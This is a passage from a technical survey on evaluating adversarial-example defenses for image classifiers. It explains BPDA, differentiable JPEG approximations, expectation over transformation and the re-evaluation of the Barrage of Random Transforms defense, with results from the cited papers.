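Guo and colleagues had reported more than 60% accuracy for their strongest defenses at a normalized perturbation size of 0.01, the smallest they considered. At that size, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% on an Inception-v3 network and succeeded in 100% of targeted attacks with randomly chosen target classes. These perturbations were a sixth of the size at which quilting had kept about 65% accuracy in the transfer experiment. Since adversarial examples existed at such a small size, the high accuracy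 must have been due mostly to attacks that were poorly suited to finding them. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full details of the process.

### Making JPEG differentiable

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, had already taken a different route with JPEG. Nearly all of the algorithm, including the conversion of colors and the split into wave patterns, is ordinary arithmetic with a usable derivative. Only the rounding of the wave amounts blocks the gradient. Writing [a] for a rounded to the nearest whole number, Shin and Song replaced it with

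[a] + (a − [a])³.

Attackers can replace rounding with the function [a] + (a − [a])³, where [a] is a rounded to the nearest integer. This function differs from the rounded value by at most 0.125, and its slope is 3(a − [a])², which is about 0.008 at a = 3.05 and 0.48 at a = 3.4. The identity function has the same slope everywhere, but this function is steepest where a small change in a could change the rounded value.

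One attack used a differentiable approximation of JPEG on both the forward and backward passes, and the resulting images were then tested on real JPEG. This works if the approximation is close enough. On a ResNet-50 with JPEG quality 25 and a perturbation budget of 7/255, the attack reached its target class 69.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for an attack that ignored the compression.

For that result, Shin and Song combined the gradients for three quality levels and for no compression. Images built for a single level worked much less well at other settings. The attack built for quality 25 alone succeeded 64.5% of the time at that quality, 14.2% at quality 50 and 1.3% without compression. Keeping the quality setting secret would therefore help a defender somewhat, but only until the attacker targeted several settings at once.

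*Keep It Real* compares ways of getting a gradient through compression. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after ten PGD steps. The trained stand-in is a network that Räber and colleagues trained to imitate the compressor and used only on the backward pass.

| Gradient used by the attacker | JPEG, 4/255 | JPEG, 8/255 | Hyperprior, 4/255 | Hyperprior, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
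| No attack | 70.30 | 70.30 | 78.73 | 78.73 |
| Classifier only, ignoring the compression | 65.68 | 60.76 | 48.76 | 27.16 |
| Through the compression (for JPEG, a differentiable version) | 8.72 | 5.19 | 78.84 | 78.72 |
| Identity function | 18.70 | 10.01 | 10.94 | 3.18 |
| Trained stand-in | 5.19 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Evaluating JPEG with only the first attack would have given a robust accuracy of 65.68% at 4/255, close to the clean accuracy. All three attacks that take the compression into account reduce it to below 20%. The differences among those three may partly reflect how quickly they work, since 400 attack steps through differentiable JPEG reduced accuracy to 0.26% at the same budget. With Hyperprior, the exact gradient is the worst choice and the substitute gradients work far better, so BPDA is useful even when the transformation is differentiable.

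Other parts of a defense can block the gradient too. SHIELD compresses different regions of an image at random quality levels and takes a majority vote among several networks. The vote is also non-differentiable, so *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) replaced it with the average of the networks' scores. It also averaged over the four quality levels.

Adaptive attacks do not always recover so much of the success they lose to JPEG. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks robot controllers by placing an adversarial patch in the scene. JPEG at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and including the compression in the attack raised it only to 28.7%. JPEG may remove more of this perturbation than of others, or a stronger attack may yet be found.

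### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of obfuscated gradients. In each of them, an attack does worse than it logically should.

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack. Adversarial examples transferred from another model had cut the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, well below the 80% left by its designers' white-box attack.
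- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with a picture of something else.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. Random changes are normally a very inefficient way to search, as the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels illustrated, so the gradient attack should have found them first.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. With Hyperprior, accuracy under 400 steps of PGD was 79.06% at 2/255 and still 77.84% at 16/255.

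Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a defense's reported accuracy is impossible. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one defense had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a perturbation budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform gray. A classifier must treat identical images alike, so it could get at most 10% right on ten equally common classes. At a budget of 0.031, the defense's reported accuracy was 57%, but their attack reduced it to 5%.

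The symptoms can also help diagnose a weak adaptive attack. The defense in *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) rounds each color value to a few levels, passes the rounding error on to neighboring pixels and then blurs the image. With three levels and a budget of 3/255, accuracy was 79.55% under an attack that ignored the defense and 77.33% under the strongest of ten variants that used a straight-through estimator. But accuracy was 89.91% under the variant that rounded to three levels at every step, as the defender does, so using more knowledge of the defense made the attack weaker. Rounding at every step also weakened the attack on the undefended model, raising its accuracy from 0.39% to 91.61%. Belousov and colleagues explain that constant rounding constrains the gradients too much. This is a fault in the attack, which as described also omits the blur, so 77.33% is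 a doubtful measure of robustness.

A defense can hide its gradients without showing any of the five symptoms, although many researchers have treated the absence of all five as proof that it does not. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a method that adds random noise inside the network and had shown none of the symptoms. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, one version of the method raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defense.

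Another check compares the computed gradient with a measured slope. *DRIFT* (2025), a defense paper unrelated to the robot attack of the same name, moves the image a tiny distance η forward and backward along a random direction v and tests whether

(L(x + ηv, y) − L(x − ηv, y)) / 2η

matches the slope that the gradient predicts. This detects gradients that are wrong. It is less good at detecting gradients that are right but unhelpful. With rounding, both numbers are zero unless η is large enough to carry a pixel over a boundary, and the test would find perfect agreement. The paper also measures the gradients' length, which would expose that particular case.

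### Attacks that do without the gradient

An attacker can avoid the problem by using only the outputs of f(t(x)). Some attacks submit slightly different images and keep the changes that raise the loss. Others estimate the gradient from the differences between outputs. Neither kind needs t to be differentiable, because both only run it forward.

Tramèr and colleagues used this approach on k-Winners-Take-All, the defense mentioned earlier that makes a network's output jump at the slightest change. They estimated gradients from the network's outputs on 20,000 slightly perturbed copies of the input. These estimates captured the general trend across many jumps, which PGD could follow. The approach requires many evaluations, which matters more to an outsider who pays for each query than to a white-box attacker with a copy of the system.

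A transfer attack can take the gradient it needs from another model. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) used a substitute trained on the defended system's outputs to attack several defenses, including *Feature Distillation* (2018), a version of JPEG with rounding steps chosen to suit neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the defense did about as badly as no defense or worse, except for a 13.8% improvement in one setting. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, it did worse than no defense in every setting. *Feature Distillation* had also reported a black-box test, but its substitute was apparently trained without querying the defense.

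### When BPDA should fail

BPDA with the identity function depends on t(x) ≈ x. If t shifts the image ten pixels to the right, the classifier's gradient for each pixel belongs to the input pixel ten places to the left, but the identity function assigns it to the input pixel at the same position. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) exploits this weakness with a defense that applies Feature Distillation and then randomly stretches and squeezes the image over a grid, which moves pixels from their original positions while keeping the content recognizable.

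The test used 100 ImageNet images and targeted attacks. After 50 rounds of BPDA, the success rate was above 90% against total variation minimization, ordinary JPEG and 3 other transformations, but close to 0% against the new defense. When the attack also averaged over the random distortions, its success rate against the new defense rose to only 7% by the time it reached its limit on perturbation size.

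Moving pixels around is differentiable, though, so the attacker doesn't need the identity function for it. Qiu and colleagues also tried an attack that computed gradients through the distortion, ignored the compression, and kept generating images until one still worked after both. Its success rate was 40% after 50 rounds and 90% after 10,000, which took about 20 hours. They consider this too much computation to be practical. A stronger attack would probably differentiate through the distortion and use a stand-in only for the compression, but they don't report one. A transformation that is far from the identity therefore defeats the simplest form of BPDA, but it protects the defender only if there is no better stand-in for the non-differentiable part.

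BPDA also fails when the differentiable approximation is poor. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) approximated JPEG with a set of filters, but the resulting adversarial images were too weak to defeat real JPEG compression. Shin and Song had already beaten JPEG with a closer approximation. Learned approximations performed badly against the Barrage of Random Transforms, which chains many transformations.

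BPDA also fails when there are few adversarial examples to find, as when MNIST digits are rounded to black and white. High accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this from a poor substitute for the transformation, since accuracy stays high in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues advise using BPDA only as a last resort, after trying simpler ways of making the attack differentiable. They also attacked ME-Net, which discards random pixels, fills them in again and trains the network on the results. BPDA combined with averaging reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15%, and removing the preprocessing did not make the attack stronger. The remaining robustness apparently came from the retrained network, not from transforming the input at test time.

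## Random transformations and averaging over the randomness

Transforming images at random is meant to protect a classifier even if the transformation neither erases the perturbation nor blocks the gradient, because an attacker with perfect gradients still cannot know which version of the transformation the next image will go through. The attacks on random cropping and quilting dealt with this by averaging gradients over many random draws.

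### Drawing and deciding

A random transformation defense consists of a family of transformations t(x; θ), a probability distribution for the random values θ, and a rule for reaching a decision. The defender draws a new θ for every prediction. θ can be as simple as an angle, but it can also be a whole image. In Mixup Inference, which Tramèr and colleagues examined, the defender draws a second image s and classifies the blend λx + (1 − λ)s.

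The simplest defenses classify one transformed copy of the input. Others classify n copies and take a majority vote or average the class scores. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) used 500 copies in the main experiments of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. Defenses with little randomness usually need only one copy.

Using more copies makes the answer more reliable but less unpredictable. As n grows, the average score approaches its expected value,

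F(x) = E[ f(t(x; θ)) ],

which no longer depends on any particular draw. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore treats F as an ordinary deterministic classifier, and asks attackers to average enough draws to estimate it accurately before they claim success. With a single copy, the same adversarial image can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, which favors attackers who can keep trying, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*.

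A defender can keep both the values of θ and their distribution secret. Learning old values doesn't help an attacker, because the next ones will be different. The distribution normally stays the same, so an attacker who knows it, as a white-box attacker does, can run the whole defense on their own computer.

### The gradient of an average

An attacker who cannot know θ can still look for an image that does badly on average. Suppose the defender chooses among N transformations t₁, …, t_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The expected loss is

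p₁L(f(t₁(x)), y) + … + p_N L(f(t_N(x)), y).

The derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, as long as the weights don't depend on x. The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x; θ)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x; θ)), y) ].

The same holds for continuous distributions under mild conditions. The attacker can then estimate the right-hand side by drawing m values θ₁, …, θₘ, computing the gradient for each, and averaging:

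g = (1/m) · [ ∇ₓL(f(t(x; θ₁)), y) + … + ∇ₓL(f(t(x; θₘ)), y) ].

This is expectation over transformation (EOT). At each PGD step, the attacker uses g in place of a single gradient and then draws m new values for the next step. If t is also non-differentiable, the attacker computes each of the m gradients with BPDA.

If the defender averages scores, the exact quantity for the attacker to maximize is the loss of the average score, L(E[f(t(x; θ))], y), rather than the average loss. Sitawarin and colleagues point out this mismatch and also note that g is correct on average but can vary widely from one set of draws to another.

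EOT began as a way to make adversarial examples that still fool a classifier when photographed. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) altered 1,000 ImageNet images and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's target class for 96.4% of the combinations and the correct class for 0.9%. The team also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its surface. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

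The adversarial perturbations generally had to be larger when the transformations were drawn from a wider distribution. A perturbation that survived rotations of up to 30° could be smaller than one that survived rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Randomness can therefore protect a model if no perturbation within the attacker's budget works for most of the randomly drawn transformations. Whether such a perturbation exists depends on the particular defense.

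### How many samples a step needs

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. The mean is positive, so the attacker should make the pixel brighter. But a single draw gives a positive gradient only about 54% of the time. Averaging m draws keeps the mean at 1 and divides the standard deviation by √m.

| Samples averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the right sign |
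|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 62% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 98% |

An attack with 100 steps and 100 samples per step needs 10,000 gradients instead of 100. The samples within a step don't depend on each other, so an attacker with enough memory can compute them in parallel.

A 54% chance of moving a pixel value in the right direction is still useful to the attacker because PGD moves thousands of pixels at once. If every pixel value behaved like this one, independently of the others, 54% would move in the right direction and 46% in the wrong one. For a loss that is roughly linear over the step, that has about 8% of the effect of a perfect step. With 100 samples, the split is 84% to 16%, which gives 68% of the effect. The step is then eight or nine times as effective but takes a hundred times as much computation.

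### Resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299 × 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels. They then placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and filled the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defense needed no retraining, and accuracy with it was between 97.3% and 99.3% on 5,000 clean ImageNet images that all four test networks had classified correctly without it.

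Xie and colleagues tested three levels of attacker knowledge. The first attacker did not know about the defense. The second attacked a version with one fixed pattern, with the image unresized and centered in the frame. The third attacked 21 fixed patterns at once, covering five sizes and up to five positions. The table gives the percentage of images that an Inception-v3 network with the random defense still classified correctly.

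| Attack | Defense unknown | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 10/255 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack overfitted to the 21 patterns it had attacked, leaving 0.6% accuracy on those and 62.9% on random patterns. The fast gradient sign method left 30.4% on the patterns it had attacked and 32.8% on random ones, so nearly all of its effect carried over. On random patterns, a crude one-step attack again beat the more careful ones. This is not a clear example of the warning sign described earlier, because the other two attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works and may have made smaller changes.

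In another experiment, the defender could place a 330 × 330 image in any of four positions in a 331 × 331 frame. When the Carlini–Wagner attack targeted three of the positions, Inception-v3 still classified 70.2% of the images correctly in the fourth. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that even one-pixel padding is an effective defense. The result could equally show that these perturbations were fragile, since an attack that stops at the smallest successful change leaves no margin for a one-pixel shift.

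Xie and colleagues also entered the defense in a public contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, combining it with an adversarially trained network and averaging the predictions over 30 patterns per image. They came second among 107 teams with a score of 0.924, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. Every team faced the same 156 attacks, so the contest did not test an attack tailored to this defense.

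Xie and colleagues called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge. But EOT needs only a representative sample of the patterns, and drawing new ones at every step keeps it from overfitting to a fixed set. With a budget of about 8/255, Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce Inception-v3's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, and every targeted attack succeeded.

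They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws. An image that fooled the classifier on 90% of draws would pass this test only 35% of the time, and one that fooled it on 99.9% would pass 99% of the time. The adversarial images must therefore have worked on nearly every pattern. Such images still existed despite the randomness, which had only made them harder to find with the attacks that Xie and colleagues tried.

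### Random transformations in image segmentation

Segmentation models label every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or person. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested four random transformations on a model called Deeplab v2:

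- JPEG compression at a random quality between 50 and 100
- Gaussian blur of random width
- random changes to each pixel's color
- conversion to gray with random weights for the three color channels

None of them lowered the score on clean images by more than about 2%.

The attack took ten steps with a budget of 8/255. In the adaptive version, Arnab and colleagues averaged each gradient over ten draws and used BPDA for JPEG. The table gives the model's score in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last two columns give the score when the attacker mistakenly averaged over one of the other three transformations.

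| Defender's transformation | Attack ignores it | Attack averages over it | Best wrong guess | Worst wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 47.7 | 19.7 | 17.2 | 30.9 |
| Blur | 43.5 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| Color changes | 33.5 | 15.7 | 16.3 | 39.9 |
| Gray | 25.2 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 50.0 |

Without any transformation, the standard attack reduced the score to 15.5%. JPEG therefore seemed to add 32 points of protection, but only about 4 remained once the attacker averaged over it. The random color changes and gray conversion added essentially no protection. The adaptive attack required only 100 gradients per image.

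Arnab and colleagues found that very different transformations all weakened the standard attack, and concluded that JPEG is just one of many changes that networks respond to. They also disagree with the explanation that JPEG works by moving images back toward ordinary photographs. In their view, an attack that ignores the transformation fails because its perturbation fits one exact input too closely.

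The wrong guesses in the table show how much hiding the distribution might help. When an attacker prepared for JPEG but faced the gray conversion, the score was 50.0%, twice what it was when the attacker prepared for no transformation. But perturbations averaged over random gray conversions left scores of 13.6% to 22.4% against the four transformations and 24.4% against the undefended model. An attacker who didn't know which of the five systems they faced could have used these perturbations and done fairly well against all of them.

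Attackers may also be able to guess the distribution. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) observes that defenders choose from a limited set of common preprocessing steps, which attackers can approximate. It proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before classification. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defense to rely on the secrecy of such a key, but not on the secrecy of a general choice like JPEG or blur.

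### Attacks that succeed without averaging

After 2018, researchers commonly assumed that a randomized defense stops ordinary PGD and that only EOT can break it. Gao and colleagues tested this by rerunning five earlier attacks with the original code but only one gradient sample per step. They changed the number of steps and the step size where necessary.

Only two of the five targets are random input transformations: Guo and colleagues' cropping defense, and resizing and padding. Activation pruning randomly switches off units inside the network. The noise-based detector adds Gaussian noise to an image and flags the image if the prediction is unusually stable. k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic, but the earlier attack on it averaged over random perturbations.

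| Defense | Steps × samples | Step size | Success | Steps without averaging | Step size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 0.1 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 0.1 | 100% | 200 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 0.1 | 100% | 500 | 0.1 | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 × 1,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 40,000 | 0.1/255 | 98.4% |
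| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 0.2/255 | 100% | 4,000 | 0.1/255 | 96.1% |

The figure of 1,000 samples for k-Winners-Take-All is a simplification, because the original attack increased the number from 100 to 20,000 as it ran. All the attacks in the table are untargeted, so the 100% for resizing and padding is a weaker result than Athalye and colleagues' targeted attacks with the ten-out-of-ten rule. Still, the attack on resizing and padding used only 200 gradients, so it can have sampled at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, or 1.6%. The large number of patterns is therefore a poor measure of how hard the defense is to attack.

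In a simpler test, Gao and colleagues rotated 1,000 ImageNet images by random angles of up to 90° in either direction. They allowed each attack 50 gradients per image and perturbations of up to 8/255. An attack with ten steps and five samples per step succeeded on 100% of images when untargeted and 99.0% when targeted. An attack with 50 steps and one sample per step had the same success rates.

### Why PGD averages by itself

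PGD also computes a new gradient at every step, each from a new random draw. If the steps are small, the image hardly changes between them, so successive gradients are like repeated samples at the same point. The net change in a pixel's value then depends on how many steps raised it and how many lowered it. Gao and colleagues call this an implicit expectation across iterations.

In the earlier example, each single-sample step had a 54% chance of moving the pixel in the right direction. After 101 such steps, the pixel's net movement is in the right direction about 79% of the time. Averaging 100 gradients before taking one step gives 84%. The separate steps do slightly worse because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, not its size.

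Large steps can spoil this. Over 100 steps of 2/255, random ups and downs alone would typically move the pixel about 20/255. With a budget of 8/255, the projection would keep cutting these movements short, so the pixel's position would no longer reflect the balance of all the steps. With steps of 0.25/255, the typical random movement is only 2.5/255, which fits within the budget. This matches the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, where PGD without averaging worked better with small steps and EOT worked better with larger ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that averaging makes the gradients reliable enough to justify a larger step.

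This mechanism can't explain the table's row for resizing and padding, where the listed step size of 0.1 is larger than the whole range of 16/255 (0.063) within which a pixel may move. Each step therefore sends the pixel to one end of its range, so its position doesn't accumulate the effects of earlier steps. The gradient from a single pattern was presumably similar enough to those from other patterns to be used in their place.

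### When averaging helps

To find out when EOT is worth the extra computation, Gao and colleagues increased the randomness. They added Gaussian noise to ImageNet images and used existing networks trained on equally noisy images. This defense also provides a mathematical certificate of robustness, but they used it only as a source of adjustable randomness. The defense classified each image by majority vote over 500 noisy copies.

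With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, PGD without averaging did well if it ran for enough steps. At 0.5, averaging had a clear advantage. Using 1,000 gradients, a targeted attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps and ten samples per step, but on 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one sample per step. That standard deviation was about 16 times the attacker's budget of 8/255, and the network's accuracy on images with that much noise was only 57%.

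Few transformation defenses of the time had that much randomness. Adding more usually requires retraining the classifier on transformed images, and Gao and colleagues prove for a simple model that this retraining removes some of the protection the randomness provides. Tramèr and colleagues had reached a similar practical conclusion, that adding randomness rarely helps a defense that has no principled reason for using it.

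When EOT does no better than PGD, the result is therefore hard to interpret. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found that EOT was no stronger than PGD against its own random defense and took this as a sign that the ordinary gradients were reliable. That inference is reasonable, and the paper supports it with attacks of up to 1,000 steps, but the result also suggests that the randomness did little to hinder the attacker. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning a standard attack before trying EOT, because a defense that only a sophisticated attack can break looks stronger than one that PGD can break. They do not suggest dropping EOT from evaluations.

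Even a perfect average over the random draws won't match the gradient for each individual draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied defenses that rebuild images with a random generative model, and found a mean correlation of only about 0.17 between the averaged gradient and the gradient for the draw the defender used. The paper therefore describes EOT as a transfer attack, because it optimizes against the whole collection of draws but is tested on a single one. An attacker who doesn't know the draw can't avoid this mismatch. The averaged gradient is still useful, since two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a correlation of about 0.02.

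Randomness helps the defender more when the attacker can only send queries. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary of their work, Gao and colleagues say that randomness adds noise to the attacker's search and makes it hard to find reliable adversarial examples with few queries. Averaging works here too, but each sample takes another query. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested a query attack that repeated each query up to ten times and averaged the outputs, which raised the limit from 1,000 queries per image to 10,000. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one existing random defense and about 70% against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defense, which randomly rescales the network's scores instead of changing the input.

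An attacker may also be able to work out the transformation from the system's answers and then do the averaging on their own computer, where sampling requires only computing time. Gao and colleagues note that a defender could prevent this by changing the distribution of transformations over time.

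## Many transformations in random order: the Barrage of Random Transforms and its re-evaluation

Averaging gradients over random draws works as long as some perturbation within the budget fools the classifier on most of those draws. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried to make the draws so varied that no such perturbation exists. Their defense, BaRT, puts each image through up to ten transformations from a pool of 25, in random order and with random settings. In NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article about the same work, the team reports that it could defeat any single transformation every time, and that earlier researchers had broken combinations of up to three.

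### How BaRT transforms an image

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists ten groups of transformations. They reduce color precision, add JPEG noise, swirl the image, inject random noise, disturb its wave components, zoom in, shift its colors, change its contrast, turn it gray or remove noise. For each image, the defender

1. chooses k transformations at random, without repeats,
2. puts them in a random order,
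3. draws random settings for each, such as the strength of the swirl, and
4. applies them one after another and classifies the result.

If π is the random order, the system computes

f( t_π(k)( … t_π(2)( t_π(1)(x) ) … ) ).

The textbook gives n!/(n − k)! as the number of possible sequences of k transformations from a pool of n. A pool of 25 allows 6,375,600 sequences of five and about 12 trillion sequences of ten, not counting the random settings.

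The true number may be lower. *Beware the Black-Box* rebuilt BaRT with advice from BaRT's designers. It used at most ten transformations on color images and at most eight on gray ones, where two of the ten groups don't apply. That would fit a rule of one transformation per group, though the paper doesn't state one. Under such a rule, there would be at most 2⁵ × 3⁵ × 10!, or about 28 billion, sequences of ten, with the maximum reached when five groups have two transformations and five have three. No attacker could try them all in either case but, as with resizing and padding, the count is a poor measure of how safe the defense is.

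An ordinary classifier performs poorly on images this distorted. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, Raff and colleagues therefore took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 50 more passes through the data on images with a random number of transformations, from zero to five.

### The ImageNet results

The original evaluation accounted for both non-differentiability and randomness. Raff and colleagues attacked with PGD and averaged each gradient over 10 or 40 random draws. To get a gradient through a transformation, they used BPDA with a small network trained to reproduce the transformation's output. The network took as input the image, the coordinates of each pixel and the random settings.

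The table gives accuracy in percent. For top-5 accuracy, an answer is right if the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78 | 94 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78 | 94 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 93 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65 | 85 | 16 | 51 |
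| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65 | 85 | 36 | 57 |

BaRT lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and kept 36% accuracy under attack, 24 times that of the adversarially trained network. With ten transformations, the success rate of two targeted attacks fell to 0%. Raff and colleagues tested perturbation budgets of up to 32/255, four times the 8/255 common in other work.

The factor of 24 is due in large part to a weak baseline. The adversarially trained Inception did less than one point better than the ordinary one, so its training had given it almost no protection against this attack. It is also surprising that clean accuracy was identical with five and ten transformations, because adding transformations generally lowered it in other tests.

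### BaRT on smaller images

On CIFAR-10, adding transformations reduced clean accuracy far more. *Beware the Black-Box* tested BaRT with a transfer attack whose substitute model was trained on the same data as the defense, without querying it. The table shows accuracy in percent. The attack is untargeted and iterative, and it uses momentum.

| Transformations per image | Clean images | Attacked images |
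|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 38.4 |
| 1 | 85.7 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 44.5 |
| 7 | 61.1 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 48.7 | 36.5 |

A single transformation did better than ten on both counts. With ten, the network misclassified so many clean images that the defense was slightly worse than no defense. BaRT looked better when the attacker could label the whole training set by querying the defense. In that setting, every version beat the undefended network by at least 12 points.

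The transformations reduced clean accuracy less on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. Eight transformations lowered it from about 94% to 72%, and the defense improved accuracy against most of the attackers tested. But eight transformations protected no better than four or six. The paper concludes that defenders have to choose the set of transformations separately for each dataset.

### Exact gradients instead of learned ones

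The result of the ImageNet evaluation depended on how closely the learned approximations matched the real transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. BaRT's designers helped with the details but couldn't release their code or weights, so Sitawarin's team rebuilt the defense with 26 transformations, applied ten to each image and retrained a ResNet-50 on the transformed images.

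An attacker can directly compute a usable gradient for many of BaRT's transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues made this possible for JPEG and color reduction by replacing the rounding step with Shin and Song's smooth version. They then ran 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16/255, changing only the source of the gradient. The second row of the table shows a version of BaRT with only the 21 differentiable transformations. All figures are accuracy in percent.

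| Defense | No attack | Learned stand-ins | Identity function | Exact gradients where they exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT, 26 transformations | 88.10 | 52.32 | 36.49 | 25.24 |
| Differentiable ones only | 87.43 | 65.28 | 41.25 | 26.06 |

BaRT seemed to keep 52% accuracy against an attack that used learned stand-ins for its transformations. An attack that used exact gradients, with stand-ins only where there was no alternative, cut that to 25%. Even an attack that treated the transformations as doing nothing was stronger than the one with learned stand-ins. Räber and colleagues found the opposite for learned compression, where a trained stand-in gave the strongest attack, but they had only one transformation to imitate.

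The last column also suggests that the non-differentiable transformations added very little protection. About nine in ten random sequences from the full pool must have contained at least one of them, yet accuracy was no higher than when they were excluded.

### Why the stand-ins failed

Sitawarin and colleagues offer four explanations. One is that each output pixel of the stand-in networks depends on too small an area of the input. Each network has five layers in which a pixel depends on neighbors up to two pixels away and one layer in which it depends on neighbors one pixel away. An output pixel can depend only on input pixels within 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 pixels of it, while the images are 224 pixels wide. If a random crop keeps the central quarter of the picture and enlarges it to full size, the pixel that ends up in the corner has moved 56 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Only the pixels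 in the middle 4% of the output have moved 11 pixels or less in each direction.

Training may also have failed to produce a good imitation where one was possible. Sitawarin and colleagues say in a workshop talk that the stand-ins overfit to their training images. All of the stand-ins reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but an error just under that limit means that a typical pixel is off by almost 0.1, more than the 0.063 by which the attacker may change it.

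The stand-ins were trained to match the transforms' outputs, but even a small output error would not guarantee the accurate gradients the attack needed. NVIDIA reasons that if one function approximates another, their gradients should be close too, which isn't true in general. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10.

The stand-ins had also been trained on untransformed photographs, which differ from the images they received during the attack. The seventh transformation in a sequence, for example, receives a picture that the first six have already swirled, grayed or covered in noise.

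The last explanation is that errors multiply along the chain. With ten transformations, the gradient on the input is

J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J₁₀ᵀ · ∇ᵤL,

where J₁ is the Jacobian of the first transformation applied and u is the fully transformed image. One bad factor can ruin the whole product. Ten fairly good ones may not be enough either. If each stand-in's gradient had a correlation of 0.8 with the true one and the errors were independent, the correlation after ten of them would be about 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. The identity function makes errors too, but for some transformations, such as adding Gaussian noise, it is exactly right.

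Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that random defenses use only differentiable transformations. This advice is mainly about evaluation. If gradients are hard to compute, which a defender might see as an advantage, the defender lacks a reliable attack for testing whether the transformations work. The defender also can't use adversarial training, which relies on the same gradients.

### A better-tuned defense

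BaRT's designers did not justify their choice of transformations and settings, so poor tuning could have caused its failure. To rule this out, Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defense of this type they could. They started from 33 differentiable transformations, including blurs, edge detection and flips, and gave each one either an adjustable strength or an adjustable probability of being applied.

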